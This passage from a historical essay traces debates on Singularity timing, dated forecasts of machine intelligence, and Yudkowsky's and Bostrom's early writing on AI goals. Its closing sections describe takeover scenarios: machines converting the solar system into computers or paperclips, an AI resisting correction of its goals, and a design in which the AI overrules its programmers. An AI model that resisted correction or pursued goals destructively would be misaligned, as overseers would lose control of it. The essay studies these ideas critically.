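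He had two further reasons to doubt that one small group would leave everyone else behind. America built nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from building them. Advanced projects also need specialists in many fields, so a small group soon lacks some of the knowledge it needs. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep advancing indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. The second reason applies less to machines than to people. If one program could learn a specialist's skills, its owner could copy it into as many fields as the computers allowed.

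### Hard and soft takeoff

The terms *hard takeoff* and *soft takeoff* come from Vinge. Hanson's comment already quoted him describing a "soft take-off" that would take about a century. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September 1998, Vinge described three possible futures: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and no Singularity, or none that anyone could recognise. He gave no dates or durations for them there, but in 1993 he had wondered what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after machines woke up, which gives some idea of what he meant by a hard takeoff.

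Joking that it was foolish to bet, he then ranked the possibilities from most to least likely:

1. A very hard takeoff, from networks made of many small computing units.
2. No Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. In joint third place, people who amplify their own intelligence, and "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for a global superorganism made up of people and their machines.

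Vinge's two favourite possibilities were opposite extremes, and he ranked the gentler ones below them. This makes sense if software is the main obstacle, because people would either never overcome it or overcome it when fast hardware already existed, as in Yudkowsky's snap. But Vinge did not think that the route fully determined the speed. He agreed that amplifying human intelligence might be slow to develop, but thought it could become explosive once it worked.

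Vinge expected Metaman to involve a very gentle takeoff. An audience member at a 1982 artificial intelligence conference had told him it had already happened centuries ago. Sullivan had argued for much the same view on the list three days before Vinge's message. He wrote that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. The chief executive of such a company has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions based on more information processing than any human could do. In Sullivan's view, language, writing, money and law had let people form superhuman intelligences that could also reorganise themselves. He thought linking brains directly would transform individuals' lives, but an economist might notice "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

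Firms show that a system can exceed any human's abilities and improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion. But while a firm can hire more engineers, train them and rearrange its departments, it can't make each engineer think a thousand times faster or create ten thousand copies of the best one. Sullivan's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that *any* superhuman system brings sudden change than against Yudkowsky's claim about software that can rewrite itself.

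### Walls, surges and stones in a stream

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil 2002), a written exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, More distinguished three meanings of "Singularity": a wall beyond which nobody can usefully predict, a runaway AI that leaves people behind, and a surge. In 1998 he had presented the surge as an alternative to a Singularity. He now called it one kind of Singularity, because it would still be very brief by historical standards and would change people radically. These changes would come in stages, however. He thought it fairly likely, for instance, that people would achieve very long lives before superintelligence.

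Kurzweil had already discussed walls and surges with the roboticist Hans Moravec, using simple equations. Both assumed that knowledge about building computers grows at a rate proportional to the computing power available. Kurzweil first assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, which makes both grow exponentially. Moravec objected that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. For example, a method that halves the calculation needed and a chip that does twice as much calculation together give four times the result. If computing power grows exponentially with knowledge, as this suggests, both reach infinity at a finite date.

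They agreed that Kurzweil's assumption was too pessimistic and Moravec's too optimistic, and looked for one in between. Kurzweil found that if spending on computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and the equations still reach infinity. He concluded that a "rather subtle difference in our assumptions" determines whether growth reaches infinity or only surges.

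The difference is subtle mathematically, but it may not matter much in practice. Suppose that computing power is proportional to knowledge raised to the power *p*. Any *p* above 1 leads to infinity, and the time it takes is 1 / ((*p* − 1) × the starting growth rate). If knowledge starts out growing at 10% a year, this gives the following times:

| Value of *p* | Time until the equations reach infinity |
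|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 100 years |
| 1.01 | 1,000 years |
| 1 | Never |

If *p* is only just above 1, growth will look exponential for centuries. To predict a sudden change, a forecaster needs evidence that *p* is well above 1, but neither Kurzweil nor Moravec estimated *p*. Kurzweil did report that the doubling time for computing had fallen from three years to one over the twentieth century, which shows acceleration but not whether it would continue to infinity.

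More replied mainly that equations like Kurzweil's leave out factors that slow change. In his work with businesses, he had seen many customer-management software projects fail, even though the software worked, because managers had not adapted procedures and staff incentives to it. Programming tools were improving slowly, and fuel cells had gone decades without wide use. He thought the slower parts of technology and society would hold back the faster ones, perhaps by two years, perhaps by twenty. If practice later caught up with technology, the last stage might even be quicker than Kurzweil's equations implied.

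Kurzweil compared cultural and religious resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. He wrote that some people still ploughed with oxen, but this had not slowed Intel down. He also wrote that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly altered the long-run trends, and that organisations that could not adapt would lose to those that could.

The oxen example is fair, because Intel needs nothing from those farmers to design a chip. It does need factories, electricity and specialised equipment, and it can't work around a shortage of those. More's badly run customer-management projects fall between these two cases. They delay the benefits of computers, but they slow the development of better computers only if they reduce the sales that pay for it. More's argument is therefore strongest for effects in the world, and Kurzweil's for progress within the computer industry.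 Even so, Kurzweil calculated that their estimates for the Singularity might be only about five years apart.

### More's brakes in 2025

In *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, published in June 2025, More again expected economic, organisational and psychological obstacles to turn the Singularity into a surge. In *The Non-Singular Singularity*, published that August, he distinguished accelerating change from an intelligence explosion and from a prediction horizon, and asked whether people could keep the acceleration while avoiding the other two.

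One reader of the August essay doubted that there was any acceleration. By this reader's figures, American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, a fall from about 2.1% a year to 1.7%. In a reply, More apparently agreed that recent decades did little to support a smooth exponential path to the Singularity, and that economic growth had so far shown no sign of speeding up. He added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, more like a phase change. Water being heated, for example, gives little sign that it is about to boil.

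This answer means that the productivity figures don't count against a Singularity, but also that past growth is not evidence for one. Someone who expects a change of phase has to explain what will cause it and how people could see it coming. By More's own reasoning, productivity figures would be a poor warning sign in any case. If businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology, machines could become much better at research long before the effect showed up in the national accounts.

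## Trend lines and dated forecasts

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil expected a break to come from an old trend continuing, rather than from a change of phase. The price of computing had fallen for a century. If it kept falling, a machine with as much computing power as a human brain would one day cost less than a good bicycle. Machines could take over much of the world's thinking without anything unusual happening to the price curve. A forecaster can estimate how much computing a brain does, extend the curve until a cheap computer does as much, and read off the date.

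### From the retina to the brain

Moravec used this method in his books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998). *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) based its estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina's job fairly well, and programmers had written robot vision programs that do something similar. The estimate took three steps and measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

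1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports on edges and movement in one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second, so the retina makes ten million detections a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

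Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once about 100 million MIPS of computing power cost about $1,000. A personal computer in 1997 managed a little over 100 MIPS, so computers had to improve a millionfold, which is about twenty doublings. Their power had doubled every two years for decades after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. At these rates, twenty doublings from 1997 would take until 2037, 2027 and 2017 respectively. Moravec expected the hardware in the 2020s.

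Moravec used chess to check the estimate. Deep Blue analysed positions about as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, which is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and it played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed plausible too.

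*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* contains several replies to the article, including that of Hanson (1998). Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a flat and specialised tissue, could stand in for the whole brain. He compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes and found that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, when his numbers make it 10 to 100 times too large. He then counted the signals between clusters of neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

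The estimates therefore ranged from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. This ten-thousandfold difference amounts to only about 13 doublings, which shifts the forecast by 13 years if computers double in power every year and by 27 if they take two years. A major strength of the method is that, as long as the exponential trend holds, even a very poor estimate of the brain's computing power gives a tolerably accurate date.

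Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 1 trillion operations a second in 1974 to 10 trillion in *Mind Children* and 100 trillion in *Robot*. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10,000 computer would match the brain's power by about 2020 or 2030, and *Robot* predicted that a $1,000 computer would do so by about 2030. His earlier forecasts gave much sooner dates but depended on funding that never came. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain's power in about ten years.

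By 2004, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded the *Mind Children* figure, at a cost of about $6 million. The machine showed no sign of intelligence, but nobody had tried to make it intelligent.

### Whether computing power sets the pace

A forecast date for the hardware is of little use if intelligence depends mainly on something other than hardware. Moravec claimed that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get faster computers. This seemed to conflict with history, because computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990 while AI advanced slowly.

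In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) answered that AI researchers had not benefited from the improvement in computers. They used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets fell as fast as prices, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout this period, which he equated with the brainpower of an insect. After 1990 their computers became faster, passing 100 MIPS by 1997, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

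Hanson pointed out that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, then, oddly, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. He added that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because the work obviously needed fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems where programs seemed to be limited by a lack of knowledge.

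Moravec replied with a simple model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a computer that costs the same. If the price of computing halves every year, their computers match a brain in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of the researchers and giving the rest eight times the computing power moves the date to year 17. Keeping only ten researchers moves it to year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power.

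Both were partly right. Programs needed vast knowledge, as Hanson's researchers believed, but they eventually got most of it by training on huge amounts of text, which takes far more computing than running the finished program. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took about 10^23 operations. A machine running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would need about 32 years to do this, and GPT-3 was much less capable than today's models.

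Moravec foresaw that large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, would learn from data and that engineers would copy the results into many robots. Yet he thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when millions of natural ones were available. His point about copying undermines this argument. A company can afford to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one system because it can then sell access to copies to millions of people.

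Sandberg had asked how much algorithms mattered. They turned out to matter a great deal, because better methods have repeatedly cut the computing needed for a given result. A forecast based only on hardware prices leaves this out, so its date can be too late even if its estimate of the brain's computing power is right.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) turned the price curve into a general law. He argued that evolution speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to create the next, and that technology continues this process. He added that people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful, which makes the growth rate itself grow.

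His main evidence was the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted a curve to these machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
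| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The curve reaches the level of one brain near the end of 2023 and ten billion brains in 2049. His brain estimate is 200 times Moravec's, but he assumed that the simple calculations in a neural network would cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones. These differences nearly cancel, so the two men arrived at similar dates.

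To explain the curve, Kurzweil again assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, as in his discussion with Moravec, but he let spending on computers grow at a rate of its own. The percentage growth rate of computing power is then proportional to spending. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate. (The solution Kurzweil printed is wrong, because it raises a constant to the power of t², which is much slower. His equations do lead to the kind of curve he fitted.)

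However, the explanation does not fit his data. The curve's growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, so under his model spending on computers should also have risen 3.4-fold, but it rose many thousandfold. The model can match the data only if each dollar bought far less progress at the end of the century than at the beginning, which is the falling research productivity that Thorstad later emphasised.

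The acceleration also stopped. For 2025, the formula gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000. A leading graphics card of that year, priced at about $2,000, does around 100 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, which is about a thousandth of the formula's figure per dollar. The card is faster with the much less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, but it still falls short by a factor of more than fifty. The card comes much closer to Moravec's target of 100 trillion instructions a second for $1,000.

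For Kurzweil, the Singularity was a very steep part of a smooth curve. Growth would stay finite, though too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and he thought people could already say meaningful things about life afterwards. He therefore expected both the pace of change and what drives it to shift, but he rejected most of Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee what follows the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2025 text, treats the law of accelerating returns as Kurzweil's proof that the Singularity is inevitable, but fitting a curve to past data cannot prove that the trend will continue.

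### Choosing what to plot

Kurzweil applied his law to biological evolution as well as technology. In his account, the first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, while major innovations now take only a few years. He wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives a similar total, 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises continuously, the total is about 14,800.

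Nobody has a unit for measuring a year's progress. Kurzweil relied on the shrinking time between important events, so his result depends on which events he counted. People also know the recent past in much more detail. If a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on, down to ten years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before, and the series seems to be heading for an explosion of progress right now. A historian who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found an explosion due at about that time.

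The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected many of the milestone lists that Kurzweil later used, argued that the milestones also fit an S-curve, which looks exponential at first but then levels off. He thought the pace of change was already near its peak.

Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expected a new one to take over whenever an old one levelled off. Computer makers had already moved from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moravec added that engineers in the mid-1970s had given detailed reasons why chips could not get much smaller, even though research laboratories already had solutions.

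Four successful handovers are encouraging but do not guarantee a fifth. Jet engines took over when propellers neared their limits, yet airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. In computing, neither the nanotubes that Kurzweil favoured nor the quantum devices that Moravec described have replaced silicon transistors. Companies have instead improved silicon chips and bought far more of them. This rise in spending is the opposite of what happened during Moravec's long stall, when shrinking budgets cancelled out falling prices.

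Alexander Chislenko objected to forecasting from trend lines in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He and his son had once calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Futurists, he wrote, had first plotted population, then energy use when population growth slowed, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally pay most attention to "the parameters that are just about to peak" because those are the most exciting at the time, and that all of history then looks like preparation for that one parameter's explosive growth.

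Von Foerster's date for infinite population is a good example of what Chislenko meant. But Chislenko's remark was premature as a forecast about computers, whose power has kept growing in the 28 years since. He also gave no way to tell in advance which curve was about to flatten. His better advice was to study what produces a trend before extending it. A doctor, for example, can explain why a boy will stop growing before his growth slows.

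### Scoring the dates

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's two best-known forecasts, that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The table lists these with the other dated forecasts. Solomonoff's dates come from adding up his most likely intervals.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
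|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not before 2001 | Wrong |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machine that reads almost any English text and uses what it learns, about 1992 to 2020 | A few years late |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second for $10,000, about 2020 or 2030 | Early: possible before 2015 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | First half right, second half open |
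| Drexler, Szabo and five other Extropians, 1995 | Estimated dates for indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing asteroid eaters | Neither exists |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion instructions a second for $1,000, 2020s or about 2030 | Close |
| Yudkowsky, early target | Singularity in 2005 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Brain's computing power for $1,000, about 2023 | Missed by his own estimate of the brain |
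| Kurzweil | AI that can do everything a human can, by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Singularity, 2045 | Open |

Forecasts about computer hardware were the most accurate. Good had no trend to extend, and Yudkowsky's date was a goal for a project he hoped to carry out. The 1995 forecasts, which Maxwell Tabarrok revisited in 2023, concerned medicine and engineering in space, where nothing has improved as steadily as computer chips. Solomonoff's date was reasonably accurate, but he expected a general theory of problem solving to come first, and engineers had not agreed on one when they built machines that can read.

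Kurzweil's forecasts about daily life have been less accurate than his forecasts about hardware. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports how volunteers graded forecasts he made in 1999.

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 were about evenly right and wrong, but *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* rates more than half of those for 2019 as strongly wrong. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, graded him more harshly and put his accuracy at 7%. The gap shows how much a score depends on the grader when a forecast is vague or half right.

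Some also suspect that forecasters choose dates they might live to see. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reproduces a passage in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, his former postdoctoral student. Maes had plotted when people expected to be able to upload their minds, and each date fell around the forecaster's seventieth birthday. Critics have called her data poor and her single dates misleading. Still, Good would have been in his eighties at the end of 2000, as would Kurzweil in 2029 and Vinge and Moravec in 2030. Four cases prove little, and a hopeful forecaster can be right, but the pattern is a reason to check the argument behind a date with extra care.

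### Machines and the economy in December 2026

In recent years, people have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

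The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

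Todd attributes part of his error to his choice of trend. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also misread percentages. On a steady exponential path, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Over a year or two, then, extending the latest trend would have worked better than most experts' judgement.

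Longer forecasts have gone wrong even when the trend held. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a much more careful version of Moravec's method, estimating how much computing it would take to train a machine with human abilities and when someone could afford it. Her median date was in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of her assumptions have held up, but her date now looks about twenty years too late. Moravec's cruder estimate may turn out to be closer, partly by luck, because two of his omissions offset each other. He left out the cost of training, which pushed his date earlier, and the billions of dollars companies would spend on it, which pushed his date later.

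Current forecasts cluster near the old dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the same transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in June 2026 that human-level AI would come "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year", according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. He had said in January that it might still need one or two big breakthroughs, and price curves cannot predict when those will happen.

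A break has already happened in mathematics. Machines are finding hundreds of proofs that people had sought for decades, so both the rate of progress and its driver have changed. The economy shows no comparable break. Todd had expected no large effects on output or employment by now and says there have been none. The commentator Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, agrees that the forecasts of rapid improvement were right, but finds the missing growth and job losses more puzzling as a result.

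It is less puzzling given the size of the world economy. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, which was more than superforecasters had estimated for the end of the year but less than a tenth of 1% of world output. Revenue is only a rough guide to what AI adds, since users may gain much more than they pay and some of the money merely replaces other spending. If revenue did measure the addition exactly, and doubled every year, AI would add less than one percentage point to annual growth in each of the first four years, more than one in the fifth and nearly three in the sixth.

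## From hope to alarm, 1996 to 2003

While others argued over when superintelligence would arrive, Yudkowsky wanted it as soon as possible. As a boy, he had read a passage by Vinge about the point where extrapolation breaks down, and knew at once that he would spend his life on the subject. He was 17 when he wrote the first version of *Staring into the Singularity*, which *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates to 18 November 1996. By 2003, he and Bostrom were both warning that a superintelligence with the wrong goal could kill everyone. They still expected it to be enormously powerful, but now worried much more about its goals.

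### Siding with the machines

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge, Yudkowsky warned that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether superintelligent machines would improve people or take them apart for their atoms. If it came down to "Us or Them", he would side with the machines.

1. Questions about what is good have true answers, as questions in physics do.
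2. People do not know the answers.
3. A superintelligence would be better at finding them, more likely to be influenced by them and better able to act on them.
4. People should therefore build one, even though they cannot tell what it will do.

If the machines did exterminate people, he wrote, their reasons would be so compelling that anyone given the same intelligence would agree to die.

Yudkowsky knew that the argument depended on its first step. Morality might instead be arbitrary and differ between observers, in which case he could be "suicidally wrong". He accepted the risk because he ranked even hypothetical goals that reason might support above the goals that evolution had happened to give him.

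The third step is weaker than Yudkowsky realised, because a machine might know what is right and not care. He later recalled that this had not worried him because he had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, and because nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee example shows that moral reasoning requires intelligence, but not that intelligence makes anyone good, since some swindlers are clever.

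In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky described how he had tried to make the case for building a superintelligence inescapable. He had reasoned that if anything has value, a superintelligence will probably discover what it is, and if nothing does, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than the present one. Building the machine therefore seemed to risk nothing, but the argument covers only the first two cases in this table.

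| What is true | Result of building a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Moral facts exist, and the machine acts on them | Very good |
| Nothing has any value | Neither good nor bad |
| Moral facts exist, but the machine pursues something else | Possibly terrible |
| Value depends on what people care about | Terrible if the machine cares about something else |

For the same reason, Yudkowsky called it a "hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals, meaning any that people simply imposed on it. A machine told to serve humans might, after rewriting itself, take "humans" to include robots or "serve" to mean exterminate, and it would still pursue the goal. He preferred a machine that pursued a goal only because logic supported it. If the machine's reasoning went wrong, logic would no longer support the goal and the machine would stop.

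This appealing safeguard works only if the faulty reasoning produces no goal at all. A machine that reached a wrong answer about what is good would keep acting, just like one with a corrupted order to serve humans.

### Bostrom's park benches

Bostrom contradicted Yudkowsky's third step in the same discussion. He thought it was a mistake to believe that a sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and choose a worthier goal. In his view, that tendency was at most a fact about human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible.

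The example separates intelligence, or skill at reaching goals, from the goals themselves. Chess programs show the same separation. A strong program searches for moves that raise its score, and if a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search will be just as good at finding moves that lose. A chess program cannot reflect on its purpose, so this does not prove that a superintelligence would keep a silly goal. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that reflection would lead every mind to the same goal.

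Bostrom was not alarmed, because he found it "hard to imagine why somebody would choose to build such a superintelligence". He expected designers to give a machine their own values, and the machine to keep them. He thought a machine could end up with unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake.

That confidence is why he thought the designers' values would be a guide to the future. A forecaster could list the values that influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared. Each value would correspond to an end state, such as a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible, and the world would probably settle into one of these states. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis.

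It has an uncomfortable implication that he did not pursue in 1998. If a superintelligence rearranges all the matter it can reach to suit one value, a small mistake about that value affects everything. The forecast also fails, because we could no longer infer the machine's goals from those of its designers.

### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was in a hurry partly because he feared a war fought with molecular machines. In March 1999, Lyle Burkhead, another subscriber to the Extropians' list, quoted Yudkowsky's estimates. The most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, but Yudkowsky expected such a war before 2015. His most optimistic date for the AI was 2006, and his earliest date for the war was 2003. A subscriber called den Otter concluded that they needed a spacecraft to escape in, while Yudkowsky wanted to build the AI before the war began.

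The war has not happened, and nobody has built the machines needed to fight it. But at the time, the forecast made caution look dangerous, because more years spent on safety meant more years in which the war might start.

In April 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new mailing list in *LIST: Singularitarians*. He praised the Extropians' list for its "sparkles of concentrated future shock" but reported complaints that it had too little discussion of practical matters and of what to do now.

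Another list, SL4, followed in February 2000. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised. He explained that October that the scale was supposed to measure which ideas no longer shocked a person, but that most people used it for the ideas that fascinated them. Someone at level 2, for example, could discuss exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". Level 4 included the Singularity, so subscribers could skip the argument over whether to take it seriously and discuss how to bring it about.

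At a Foresight Institute gathering in May 2000, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with Yudkowsky about starting an organisation. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that July. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes its mission as building safe advanced AI because of the enormous good such a system could do. Yudkowsky started the institute to build advanced AI, though it later became known for its warnings about the technology. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

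### Creating Friendly AI

Within a year, Yudkowsky had stopped relying on a superintelligence to become good by itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a book-length attempt to design one that would help people and not harm them. The institute published it on 15 June 2001, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft among the Extropians for comment. By his later account, he first took up the problem as a precaution, in case there was no objective morality for a machine to find.

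In 1998 his whole plan was for a machine to discover objective morality. In the 2001 text he listed such a discovery among the "philosophical crises" that might make a machine abandon everything its programmers had taught it. He also devoted a chapter to how AIs would differ from people, arguing that selfishness is an evolved trait and that a political rebellion by machines is an absurd idea. On this point he now agreed with Bostrom.

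He discussed a sceptic's story in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The AI converts the solar system into computers to work on it and exterminates humanity in the process, though not out of hatred. Yudkowsky had described a similar mistake on the list that spring as "a subgoal stomping on a supergoal", meaning that an intermediate goal had displaced the final one.

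His own 1998 plan had the same flaw. A machine whose only aim was to find out what is right would have good reason to turn the solar system into computers before it reached an answer.

In 2001 the story did not greatly worry him. He pointed out that it shocks people only because they all recognise the result as unfriendly. If programmers could build a machine that fully understood the judgements behind that reaction, it would recognise that too. Much of his design concerned how to connect this understanding to the machine's goal, because understanding alone would not be enough. He compared three ways of storing the goal.

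- **The goal is whatever the machine's memory lists under "friendliness".** The machine can then succeed by replacing the entry with something easier.
- **The goal is a fixed description.** The machine no longer gains by changing it, but it will also resist programmers who try to correct a mistake.
- **The goal is something outside the machine, which the description may get wrong.** What the programmers say is then evidence about the real goal, so the machine has a reason to listen.

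Yudkowsky chose the third. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the machine should put the plan's chance of success at about 81%. It can do better by learning more. If it has to choose between two actions and can't tell which is friendly, it will be right half the time by guessing, but perhaps 90% of the time by asking the programmers. It therefore has a reason to ask, and to preserve its ability to ask.

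This was an advance on Wiener's advice to make sure of the purpose beforehand, because it allows for the programmers' mistakes. But it works only while the machine is unsure. Suppose the machine assigns a 99% probability to the first action being friendly, and treats the programmers as right nine times out of ten. If they tell it to take the second, it should still assign the first a probability of about 92%, so it will overrule them. A machine that becomes confident early in a wrong answer is no easier to correct than one with a fixed goal.

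The design also depends on the programmers' honesty. If a machine learned enough about human nature to suspect a 0.2% chance that its programmers were too biased to trust, nothing they told it could raise its confidence above 99.8%, which would do little harm. But if it caught them in a lie about something basic, it would have to doubt everything else they had told it, including all of its code.

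Yudkowsky still opposed slowing AI down, but he no longer thought all progress was good. The chapter on policy marks regulation and giving up the technology with a minus sign, and selective support for safer projects with a plus. Alex_Altair's wiki entry *Creating Friendly AI* summarises the argument that faster computers let programmers build an AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, but help much less with making it friendly, which depends on good design. Yudkowsky therefore saw danger in the falling price of computing, which Moravec and Kurzweil had used to date the arrival of intelligent machines.

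### A mistake by well-meaning people

Bostrom could become alarmed without changing his view of goals, just by taking mistakes more seriously. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote about events that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. One of them was a badly programmed superintelligence, such as a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. This example is almost the same as Yudkowsky's.

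He also explained why people could not learn to deal with such risks from past failures. Engineers have made bridges and aircraft safer by studying the ones that failed, but nobody would be left to study a failure that killed everyone. Humanity's long survival also does not show that the risk is small, because people can look back only on a history in which they survived. The past is therefore a poor guide to these risks even if technology develops no faster than before.

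In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) changed his example from park benches to paperclips. He imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would turn first the earth and then growing parts of space into factories. In 1998 he could not see why anyone would choose to build such a machine. By 2003 he thought "a well-meaning team of programmers" might build one by accident, by making a big mistake in designing its goals.

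Bostrom argued that the machine would also resist correction. In his view, a mind with one clear top goal has no reason to change that goal, since it judges every option by it, including changing itself. He compared this to friendship, where a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not really your friend. Yudkowsky has since made the same point by arguing that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want anyone to die.

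Bostrom saw this as a reason for hope as well as fear. If a superintelligence began with a friendly top goal, people could rely on it not to deliberately abandon that goal, so he recommended building one with an explicit top goal. Yudkowsky had warned against a version of this approach in 2001, because a machine with a fixed description of its goal would also preserve any mistakes in that description. Bostrom partly met the objection by suggesting that people ask the machine what they would have wanted after long and careful thought, but this helps only if the machine already has the goal of answering honestly.

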